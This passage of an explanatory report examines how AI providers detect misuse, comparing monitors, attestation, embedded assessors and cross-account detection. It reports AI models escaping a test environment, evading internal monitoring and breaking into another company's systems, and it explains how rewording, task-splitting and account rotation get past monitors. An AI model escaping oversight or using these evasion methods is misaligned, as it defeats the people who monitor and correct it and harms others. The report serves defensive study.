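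Self-assessment works poorly as a live filter. 凤凰网 reports that when Anthropic tried using it to block attacks, the attacks' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. When a message is blocked, attackers learn that it triggered the detector, so they can reword it and try again. Anthropic instead records the flags without telling the user, groups them by organisation every night, and sends accounts with several serious flags to its safety staff. This prevents attackers from using the system's reactions to improve their attacks, but they already have Claude's answers by the time anyone reads the flags.

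O'Shei (2026) raises a different objection in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*. A jailbreak that persuaded Claude to help might also persuade it that the conversation was harmless, whereas a separate classifier has not already been persuaded. The 54% success rate gives this worry some support, though it comes from attackers who could keep trying. O'Shei recommends keeping independent controls alongside self-assessment, and Anthropic uses self-assessment as one layer among several.

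The best evidence that self-assessment finds real harm is that it has caught misuse Anthropic's other tools had missed. In one case, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, which Anthropic reported to the US clearing house for such material. In September 2026, it led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to automate romance and investment scams. These cases don't show how much misuse still escapes both self-assessment and the older tools.

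### Human review, bans and reports

Software can handle routine violations without a person. According to *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older description of Anthropic's enforcement, the company counts violations by each user and customer, and passing certain thresholds triggers automatic action or a review. People decide borderline cases and audit the classifiers. Anthropic also uses flagged outputs to adjust how it trains its models.

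How a provider should respond to a harmful request depends on whom it can identify. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends but does not require the same kind of hashed user ID that Anthropic asks developers for. If a developer doesn't attach one, OpenAI may be unable to tell which of the app's users sent the request, and then has to either ask the developer to investigate or restrict the whole app.

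Serious cases can turn into long investigations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps and systems for monitoring dissidents. Where appropriate, it passed information to the authorities and other companies. Only one case, an attempt to copy a model, involved Anthropic's most capable class of models. Their stronger safeguards might explain this, but Fable 5, one of those models, was available for less than three months of the period. Anthropic chose cases that were notable or new, so they are weak evidence of how common misuse is or how much goes undetected.

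Investigators have to connect activity across many conversations and often many accounts, which takes time. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to have a system that can investigate attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products.

All of this depends on the traffic reaching the detectors. Anthropic pays contractors, through outside vendors, to talk to its models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the biological weapons classifiers didn't run on any of these conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and most could ask the models whatever they liked. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged messages, so Anthropic could look for misuse afterwards only by going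 back to the raw transcripts.

### Monitors mostly catch what the model already refuses

Developers usually test a monitor on a collection of harmful requests and count how many it flags. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, argues that this count is misleading because flagging a request prevents no harm if the model would have refused it anyway. The count should include only requests the model would have answered.

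To measure this, Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public collections and prepared blunt, direct and indirect versions of each, all with the same aim. A blunt request might ask for a fake bank notice to steal passwords, while an indirect one might ask how a bank would word a message that gets customers to log in quickly. Karne sent every version eight times to Google's Gemma 4 31B and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

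Karne had the answers judged against the original requests, in case the indirect versions were simply milder requests. The model refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered softer versions of them. For 297 of these, it gave at least one answer that two automated graders both rated harmful.

Karne then tested seven monitors, setting each to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts and keeping that threshold for all three wordings. Four were text guards, which read only the request, and the other three read the activations of the model they protected. The table shows each monitor's recall on the indirect versions and how many of the 344 requests got past it and received an answer.

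| Monitor | Recall on requests the model refused | Recall on requests the model answered | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Every monitor did worse on the requests that the model answered. The ordinary test doesn't reveal this problem because it uses blunt wording, and Llama Guard 3 caught 94% of the requests in that form. Both the model and the monitors seem to treat blunt wording as a sign of harm, so softer wording gets past both. Karne tested this explanation by changing Qwen3Guard's internal activations to resemble those for a blunt request, without changing the text. The share of answered requests that it flagged rose from 26% to 100%.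 An adjustment calculated only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%.

This is a problem for a pipeline in which the first stage decides what the second stage reads. Setting the first detector to flag more helps only partly. Even when Karne allowed the text guards to flag 10% of harmless prompts, they still missed more than a third of the 344 requests. Karne also tested pairs of monitors at the same stage, flagging a request if either monitor flagged it. With the total false-positive rate held at 1%, no pair beat the best single monitor. Anthropic, by contrast, found that its probe and its text classifier each caught attacks that the other missed. The difference may be because Anthropic tested deliberate jailbreaks against monitors trained for a narrow set of dangers.

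Training can correct much of the weakness. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on all three wordings of harmful requests, and its recall on answered indirect requests rose from 24% to 98%. But the guard also began flagging 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings to the training data reduced that to about 1% but lowered recall to 89%. The retrained guard still flagged 9% of harmless questions that contain a violent word, such as how to "kill" a computer process, compared with 0.4% before retraining.

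Activation probes could catch harmful requests that a model answers, since its activations may still represent those requests as harmful. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested this idea on 15 open-weight models with 38 ways of reading activations in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They treat a probe's score as a mixture of two signals: how harmful the request is and whether the model is going to refuse. A probe that relies mostly on the refusal signal can't catch a harmful request that the model is fully willing to answer.

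Mishra and colleagues used requests that some models refused and others answered to separate a probe's response to the request from its response to the refusal. A probe that scores the same request higher in models that refuse it is responding at least partly to the refusal. Probes that read the activations at the end of the user's request were mostly independent of the refusal, but they performed poorly when requests were reworded. In every model, a simple classifier based on word counts ranked requests by harm better than the original Latent Guard.

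Probes that read the activations just before the reply did better, catching 44% of harmful requests, while the models' own refusals caught 32% at the same false-alarm rate. But the gain tracked the models' decisions to refuse. Part of it came from refusals that the researchers' automatic search missed because of their wording.

Both studies used open-weight models, with monitors that judged each request before the model replied. Anthropic's newer classifier and its self-assessment method also read the reply. A harmful reply can contain the same dangerous instructions whether the request was blunt or polite, so these methods may miss fewer politely worded harmful requests. Self-assessment also records whether Claude refused, so Anthropic could measure the method's recall separately on the conversations in which Claude helped.

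Flags on refused requests have some value to a provider that keeps records. Someone who has nine blunt requests refused may get an answer to the tenth by wording it more softly. A monitor that misses the tenth request but flags the other nine can still lead a reviewer to the account. This doesn't prevent harm in that conversation, but it may let the provider prevent harm in the next one.

### Which steps could run on a device?

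A phone can run the first check on text, as Meta's and Google's scam detectors do. A stronger classifier needs a powerful computer, which can belong to someone other than the AI model's provider. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that classifiers and user monitoring may also suit companies that build products on someone else's model.

Self-assessment and activation probes both have to run where the model runs. If that is the user's device, they add little computation, because they reuse what the model has already computed. But self-assessment would probably work badly on a phone, given how much lower recall was for smaller models in Anthropic's test.

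Software on a laptop can check an agent's actions before they happen if the agent runs on that laptop, but not if the agent works through a browser in the provider's data centre, as a dot does. A device can also analyse its own stored conversations and warn its user, and an employer's security staff can review flags from work computers. But the device can't compare those conversations with other customers' or suspend an account with the provider.

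## Who can switch off or alter the monitor?

A detector is useful only while it remains installed and unaltered. Deleting one from a laptop requires different access from changing one in a data centre. Whoever has that access may be the attacker, the victim or the provider.

### A user set on misuse

People control almost all the software on a computer they own. They can remove a detector, replace it with a version that approves everything, or copy it and study it for as long as they like. Promon, a company that sells protection for mobile apps, warns that attackers can bypass safety checks on a phone and use copied AI components to test attacks offline.

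A user set on misuse can simply remove an on-device detector if nothing checks that it is still there. If someone would notice its removal, the user has a reason to study how to evade it instead. Suppose one in every 500 rewordings of a forbidden request gets past the detector. A user with a copy can run a program that tries thousands of rewordings overnight, and nobody else will know about the failures. If the same detector runs on a provider's server, and the provider suspends any account after ten flagged requests, each account has about a 2% chance of getting a request through. The user would need about 50 accounts on average, and the provider may notice that they are related.

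Updates to a server-side monitor take effect at once, so a wording that evaded it on Monday may fail on Tuesday, and the user can find out only by risking another flag. A copied on-device detector never changes, so a wording that evades the copy may also work on many phones still running the same version.

A provider that runs the monitor on its own server can count attempts and suspend accounts, but it has to keep the detector private to preserve this advantage. Some guard models, such as Llama Guard, are open-weight. If a provider uses one unaltered, attackers can download the same model, test wordings on their own machines, and send only those that got past it. Retraining the guard on private data makes these tests less reliable.

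### A third party planting an injection

A device's owner can remove local software, which makes a local detector nearly useless for stopping the owner's misuse. This matters much less for scam warnings and injection checks, because the user wants that protection and an attacker who controls only a message can't uninstall the detector.

A scammer can still study the detector by installing the same app as the victims. A message that gets past the detector on one phone will probably get past it on every phone with that version. Frequent updates limit how long such a message keeps working.

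AI agents can give an outsider some of an insider's power. If an injection takes control of an agent that can change files and settings on a laptop, the attacker can use those permissions against the detector. Agents have also evaded monitoring without an attacker's help. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment, evaded the company's internal monitoring and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A detector therefore needs to run somewhere the agent it checks has no permission to change, such as a separate account on the laptop or a separate server.

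### Malware or an insider on a customer's machine

An attacker who infects a laptop with malware may gain as much control over it as its owner has. The malware can then disable the detector, even though the user still wants it to work, and the user will probably take the lack of warnings as a sign that the laptop is safe. If the malware sends requests to an AI model through the user's account, the provider's monitor can still flag them, although they will seem to come from the user.

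An employer can withhold the administrator rights that employees need to remove the detector from a work laptop, but this doesn't stop an administrator who turns against the company. One safeguard is to have the laptop report regularly to a system that the same administrator doesn't run, with an alarm if the reports stop unexpectedly. Logs that a customer keeps in its own cloud storage need similar protection, because an insider with permission to delete them could erase evidence of their own misuse.

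### The provider, or a government pressing it

The provider can alter a server-side monitor more easily than anyone else. It might raise the threshold for a flag to save money or to annoy fewer customers. A government might press the provider to flag something new, such as criticism of officials. In either case, most users would see the same app and get much the same answers. For example, the public had no way of knowing that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers weren't checking its contractors' chats.

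A local detector has an advantage here because outsiders can study it, which is also why it is weak against misuse. Independent researchers can take apart the software on a phone, compare it with earlier versions, and test what each version flags. But they can't read a list of targets out of a neural network, so they might notice that a classifier has changed without discovering what it now detects. The company that makes the app or the operating system can also send out a new version whenever it likes, possibly only to particular people. This power is central to the dispute over client-side scanning.

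### Hardening the user's device

Developers and device makers can make a local detector harder to alter in several ways. Each depends on an assumption about the device or the company behind it.

| Measure | How it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Code signing | The operating system runs only software with a valid digital signature from its maker | The signing key is still secret, and the operating system still makes the check |
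| Locked operating system | Users and ordinary apps can't change system files or other apps | The owner can't unlock the device, and it has no exploitable flaw |
| Secure enclave | A separate part of the chip holds secret keys that the main operating system can't read | The chip's design is sound, and its maker is trustworthy |
| Attestation | A server answers only after the device proves which software it is running | The device's proof is genuine, and the user needs something from the server |

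An enclave usually has too little memory for a guard model, so the model runs outside it. The enclave holds the keys that help prove nobody has modified the phone. None of these measures reliably stops someone from copying a detector to another computer and studying it there.

Attestation is the most important measure against misuse because it lets a provider refuse service to someone who has removed the detector. *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) describes how Play Integrity, Google's version for Android apps, works. Google's software on the phone gathers evidence about the app and the device, using hardware-backed signals where they are available, and sends it to Google's servers, which return a signed and encrypted token. The app developer's server can use the token to check whether the app is an untampered copy from Google's store and whether the phone is a certified model. It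 can then answer the request, refuse it or offer a reduced service. An AI company could use the same procedure to serve its model only to phones with an unaltered copy of its app, including the detector.

The token reflects the phone's state only at the moment of the check, and someone could modify the phone afterwards. Developers can request a fresh check for each action, but this is slower, so Google also offers a faster version that reuses some stored results. A check on the app's code may not cover a classifier that the app downloads separately, as WhatsApp's app does. Attestation gives a provider no leverage over a model that runs entirely on the device, because no server can withhold an answer.

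### How well the hardening holds up

SANS Institute's *Can Root Detection Be Trusted?* (2026) compared several checks for rooting, which means taking full control of a phone's operating system. The researcher tried to hide the rooting of a Google Pixel 8a in seven scenarios. A simple check for known files failed in two of them. A check for tampering while the app was running succeeded in all seven, and none of the tools used to fake Google's hardware-backed verdict worked. These results are encouraging, but they come from one recent phone with up-to-date software, and the checks might do worse on an older phone.

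Developers also have to request the right verdict. In the SANS test, Google's basic verdict gave the same result in all seven scenarios. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* explains that a rooted phone can still qualify for that verdict, so passing it is weak evidence that a detector is intact. A-SIT Plus, an Austrian security company, recommends accepting only hardware-backed attestation, arguing that this filters out low-effort attacks while keeping access for honest users.

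Some honest users would still lose access if a provider insisted on one of Google's stricter verdicts. That verdict requires security updates from the past year, and many phones stop receiving updates while their owners are still using them.

Few developers use attestation. MacDonald and Herwig examined 125,421 Android apps downloaded in April 2025, and roughly 90% contained no reference to Play Integrity or its predecessor, SafetyNet. Of the 12,847 banking apps, only 321 referred to Play Integrity. These figures probably understate the use of attestation among apps that need it, because some of the apps were old and perhaps abandoned, and an app that doesn't rely on a server has little need for it. But another 1,005 banking apps referred only to SafetyNet, which Google had shut down in January 2025. MacDonald and Herwig infer that these apps either never relied on the check for anything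 important or let users in when it fails. If an AI app let users in after a failed check, attestation would not protect its detector.

Setting up the check correctly is difficult too. Ibrahim, Imran and Bianchi studied how apps used SafetyNet and found many common mistakes. MacDonald and Herwig explain that some developers ran steps on the phone that should have run on the server. Play Integrity moves more of the work to Google's servers, so developers have fewer chances to make such errors.

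Google has suggested that apps using Play Integrity features see 80% less unauthorised use. Most of these apps also have other protections, so attestation may not account for all of the reduction. Google claims only that its separate anti-tampering tool makes modifying an app "harder and costlier", which is a fair description of hardening in general. Hardening can stop a casual user from deleting a detector, but a provider worried about skilled attackers would be unwise to rely on it alone.

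### What outsiders can check about a provider

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring. Even full disclosure wouldn't let a user confirm that a provider is running the monitor it describes.

One proposed remedy is for the provider to publish a measurement of its monitoring software. A measurement is a short code computed from the software, and any change to the software changes the code. Hardware in the data centre signs a statement of what it is running, and the customer's device checks that statement against the published code before sending anything. This is attestation in the opposite direction, from the server to the device, and attested servers for private inference rely on it.

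A matching code shows that the provider hasn't secretly replaced the detector, but not what the detector looks for. The provider could publish the detector too, but then attackers could study it offline. As a compromise, an auditor could examine the detector in private, and the provider could publish only the code of the version the auditor approved. The code still wouldn't show anything about traffic that bypasses the detector, or about what employees do with its flags.

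An audit is easier when the provider has made a definite claim. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out an example argument that the safeguards on an AI assistant's API keep the risk of misuse below a specified level. An auditor can test each step of such an argument. The Frontier Model Forum notes that outside assessors can review a company's safeguards as well as its models' capabilities. An Illinois law requires large developers to commission an annual independent audit of their compliance.

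Much depends on how freely outsiders can report what they find. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account, so readers could learn only the findings that OpenAI agreed to release. METR disclosed this condition at the top of its account, which at least lets readers allow for it.

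Tests from outside also miss some failures. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every place the model runs. The gap in Anthropic's contractor chats was of this kind. Someone testing the classifiers through an ordinary customer account would probably have found them working normally.

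### Assessors inside the laboratories

Charnock and colleagues recommend embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents much as an employee would, usually while working in its offices. In the first one, in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing one setting could make the system misclassify the agents' traffic, so that the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR thought this flaw would be very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR also found a separate bug that left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours.

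Both flaws concerned Anthropic's own use of AI rather than misuse by customers, but they resemble the contractor failure because in each case traffic did not reach a monitor that should have checked it. An assessor who measures only recall and false positives on a test set would miss that kind of problem.

Charnock and colleagues want assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. A one-off inspection soon goes out of date, and a predictable one gives a company time to prepare for it. Inspectors of nuclear sites and food factories sometimes arrive unannounced for this reason. AI companies may resist similar visits because they need time to vet the assessors and arrange secure access. They also have legitimate secrets to protect, so Charnock and colleagues would let them remove sensitive information from the reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

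In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded assessors, and OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke of "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a pilot. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether reasoning relevant to such attempts would be detectable. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed. Transluce will review OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will analyse training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

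Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually clear terms. Its staff will have six weeks of access from early December, and OpenAI must approve each of them beforehand. OpenAI pays for computing and equipment but not for the work. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask for non-public information to be removed from the report, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

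*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further restriction in Apollo's agreement. Apollo can't publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This is a useful safeguard because readers will at least know where a gap is.

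In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects to the terms, saying that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, calls Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company is quietly abandoning. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary pilot but agrees that it falls short of the promise.

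Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit, provided it has a limit.

None of this yet gives the public a check on how OpenAI monitors its customers. The first assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a further assessment of monitors, after METR stress-tested them in an earlier exercise. The published plans are also mainly about monitoring that is too weak. An assessor who discovered that a government had pressed OpenAI to search conversations for something new might have to leave that out of a public report because it was non-public information. Charnock and colleagues propose that assessors take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government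 body, but that would help little if the same government had asked for the change.

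## Can attacks spread over many accounts be found without central records?

An attacker who can't remove or alter a detector can still try to evade it by dividing a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, spreading the parts over many accounts, or working through accounts stolen from honest customers. The evidence then lies in the connections between conversations, so finding it requires comparing them. That means collecting some information from all of them in one place, though not always their text.

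### Harmless parts of a harmful task

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave an early account of the problem in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They pointed out that an attacker can split a task between models, sending the difficult but innocent parts to a capable model with strong safeguards and the easy but malicious parts to a weaker model that refuses less often. For example, a scammer might ask the capable model for a program that personalises emails from a spreadsheet, and ask the weaker one for a fake bank notice. In the paper's tests, combinations of models produced hacking scripts and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model alone. The capable model's provider may therefore have no harmful text in its records, even if those records are complete.

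In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much dividing a task helps an attacker. They wrote 50 hard biology questions that safety-trained models tend to refuse and weak models tend to get wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly. A weak model that split each question into parts, put the parts to GPT-5 and combined the replies answered 50.6% correctly. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

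The parts were also hard to detect. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the guard model Llama Guard 3 scored 0.60 on them and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks. Training it on examples of both kinds of attack raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.89.

Judging each user's history worked better than judging single prompts. The simplest way is to check a user's most recent prompts together, but an attacker can send many harmless prompts so that the harmful ones are no longer among the most recent. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues instead kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and passed them to a second model. This raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86 with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the much smaller Llama Guard. Padding the history with harmless prompts still caused many more false positives.

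More history doesn't help unless the monitor keeps track of what is suspicious in it. Pramod and colleagues cite a study in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Monitors that were only shown more history missed the task, and only one that tracked how suspicion built up caught it. In Pramod and colleagues' own tests, monitors could usually tell that a conversation contained a divided task, but were poor at identifying when the harm began. A provider may therefore recognise such an attack too late to block it.

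A device could also keep this kind of history, but a user intent on misuse could delete it or switch to another device. A provider's history has a similar weakness, because it works only if the provider can trace all the prompts to one person.

### What pooling adds

Comparing conversations is valuable because a single conversation can give only a weak signal. Suppose a detector gives every conversation a suspicion score, and harmful conversations score half a standard deviation higher on average than harmless ones. A randomly chosen harmful conversation would then score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one only 64% of the time, which is close to Llama Guard's result on divided questions.

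At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector would flag only conversations that scored at least 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average, catching about 3% of harmful ones. A provider could instead add up the scores of 30 harmful conversations from one campaign. The expected total rises in proportion to the number of conversations, but random variation grows only with its square root. If the scores are independent, the campaign's total would average 0.5 × √30, or 2.74, standard deviations above the average total for 30 harmless conversations. The provider would then catch the campaign about 66% of the time at the same false-positive rate.

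The table compares this with less favourable situations. In each one, the chance of any false alarm is 1%.

| How the detector uses the evidence | Chance of catching the campaign |
|---|---|
| One conversation alone | 3% |
| 30 devices, each judging one conversation alone | 5% |
| 30 devices, each sending a yes or no to be counted | 42% |
| 30 conversations pooled | 66% |
| 30 pooled, but scores within any group are slightly correlated (0.1) | 17% |
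| 10 harmful conversations pooled with 20 unrelated ones | 8% |
| 30 pooled, but the provider has to try 1,000 groupings | 6% |

Thirty devices that can't pool their data detect a spread-out attack little better than one device does. If each used the ordinary threshold, which flags 1% of harmless conversations, 30 harmless conversations would set off at least one alarm 26% of the time. Keeping that figure at 1% requires a much stricter threshold on every device, which would miss almost all attacks.

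The devices do far better if each sends a single yes or no, which doesn't require sending any text. Suppose each device sends a yes when its score is above the midpoint between the average scores of harmless and harmful conversations. About 60% of harmful conversations and 40% of harmless ones would get a yes, and counting the answers would catch the campaign 42% of the time.

These calculations assume that someone already knows which 30 conversations belong together. If the provider includes 20 unrelated ones, it loses most of the signal. If it tries many groupings, each one adds another chance of a false alarm, so it has to require stronger evidence for each.

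Correlation between conversations matters because honest customers can also produce groups of suspicious-looking conversations. A security firm that tests its clients' defences will have many conversations that look somewhat suspicious for the same innocent reason, and adding up their scores makes the firm look more suspicious.

A larger campaign is easier to find. With 100 harmful conversations instead of 30, a provider that had to try 1,000 groupings would still catch the campaign about 77% of the time. Attackers therefore have a reason to keep campaigns small or split them into groups that nobody connects.

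### Finding the group by its content

A provider can look for attacks spread over many accounts by clustering similar requests from different accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that does this while the conversations are still in progress (*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*).

They first built a realistic attack to test it on. An open-weight model acted as supervisor, dividing a difficult security exercise into tasks that resembled ordinary programming. It gave each task to GPT-5.2 in a fresh conversation and combined the results. The open-weight model solved none of the exercises by itself, but solved between 37% and 40% with GPT-5.2's help. At modest false-positive rates, an ordinary monitor caught almost all attacks divided within one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread over separate conversations.

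The new monitor starts with an ordinary monitor, which gives each request a suspicion score. The system then converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and places it in a cluster with similar requests from any account. If the request scores high, or its cluster contains enough suspicious requests from other sessions, a language model reads the cluster's most suspicious requests together and decides whether to refuse the new one. About 99% of traffic has almost no added delay.

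Brown, Bhargav and colleagues hid the attacks in simulated traffic and counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of campaigns, at false-positive rates of 2.4% to 3.1%. The ordinary monitor caught 75%, at a false-positive rate of 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, and a false-positive rate of about 1.5%, the new monitor caught 66% and the ordinary one 55%.

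This is a useful improvement, but the advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew, and a real service has far more than a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one. Refusing a request in 1.5% of harmless conversations would also annoy many customers. A provider would probably do better to use this kind of monitor to choose cases for review than to block requests automatically.

Six people who knew exactly how the monitor worked spent two months attacking it. They found that renaming files or rewording tasks could split one attack across several clusters. The researchers then compared each request with a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest one. The exercise also showed that the monitor catches ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers try variants of the same jailbreak from different accounts.

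The method needs one system to receive requests from all the related accounts and store the suspicious requests. The provider doesn't have to know in advance which accounts are related.

### What gave real campaigns away

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign that used Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each intrusion into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and combined the results across sessions.

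The report says that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection", but doesn't explain which detector was involved. The campaign made several requests a second at its peak, and a slower one might have escaped notice for longer. Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic mapped the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. Stored records were probably essential for this work, since the investigators had to work outwards from what they had already found.

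Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes an espionage operation against roughly 50 organisations. Anthropic believes the operators were based in Changsha, China, and identified two of them as undergraduates. A lead AI agent divided the work among many other agents running in parallel. The operation also saved its target lists, stolen credentials and instructions between sessions, so each session could continue from an earlier one.

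*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) uses this case to illustrate why checking requests one at a time is not enough. But Anthropic doesn't say what first exposed the operation, so the case can't show that comparing accounts was necessary. One careless session might have exposed it. The saved files may also have been a weakness, because sessions that load the same list of targets are easier to connect.

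The clearest evidence for comparing accounts comes from distillation attacks, in which companies copy Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, an average of fewer than 700 per account. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, as an honest customer might. The prompt looked suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

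Much of the other evidence came from information about the accounts rather than the text of the prompts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in a coordinated pattern. Moonshot used several types of account, which made the campaign harder to recognise, but request metadata matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with MiniMax's published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their services.

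Later campaigns were larger. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Some accounts in these pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the companies used the same resellers. One reseller's network, with more than 20,000 accounts, mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. A shared reseller is therefore a good reason to investigate accounts together, but it doesn't prove that one organisation controls them.

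Stolen credentials create the opposite problem, because one account then contains the activity of two people. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist targeted political parties, media and think tanks in Europe, using only API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The attacker's software rotated between the keys so that its requests blended in with the owners' requests. The attacker got into at least 14 of the 42 targets.

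A detector on the owner's devices would have detected none of this, because the attacker used the key from another machine. The provider can see the requests, but adding up an account's scores may hide the attacker among the owner's harmless conversations. Looking for a change from the owner's normal behaviour is more useful. Anthropic says stolen credentials are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for such changes. The owner could also notice an unexpected bill.

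Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. Comparing accounts might not have helped, because most of the operation's output looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist. In another case, one person in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to make fake news with a program that always requested the same batch of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. Such a regular pattern would be easy to match across accounts, though Anthropic says only that it found this operation through its own investigations.

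OpenAI's threat reports also describe divided tasks. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues discuss one from 2025 on people who used AI to get remote jobs under false identities. They asked for help with cover letters and interview questions, which are ordinary requests. The researchers argue that OpenAI needed to compare many users' histories to recognise the scheme, although they don't say what first drew its attention.

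### Comparing less than the full conversation

A provider can reduce what its staff read by grouping summaries of conversations. Clio, which Anthropic introduced in December 2024, uses a model to summarise each conversation without identifying details, then clusters similar summaries and describes each cluster. Analysts read the descriptions instead of the conversations, and Clio leaves out clusters that represent too few people. Anthropic has used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search results, even though the individual conversations broke no rules.

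Clio limits what people see, but the provider's computers must still process every conversation. The minimum cluster size could also hide a small campaign, and the provider must be able to trace a cluster back to accounts before it can ban anyone. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues say that repeatedly clustering all past conversations is too slow and expensive for live monitoring. Clio is better suited to discovering a pattern, which a faster detector can then look for.

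Another method is to compare accounts without using the conversations, which works even if a provider discards the text immediately. Payment cards, network addresses, sign-up details and the timing of requests can all link accounts. Anthropic already uses such information to find resellers' networks, and it can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of abuse. Comparing accounts this way does little against someone using a stolen key, and careful attackers can use different cards and addresses for each account.

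Account information can also reveal who a user is. Anthropic traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers from the details attached to their requests. The same technique could identify a dissident or a journalist's source, so leaving the text of requests out of the records reduces the risk to privacy but doesn't remove it.

In November 2026, Anthropic began a public beta of a system that searches logs customers keep themselves. Pogorelec reports that the system's alerts contain neither prompts nor responses. The system can connect sessions and accounts within one company. Anthropic hasn't said whether it also compares patterns between companies, which would be necessary to find a campaign that used stolen keys from 30 different customers.

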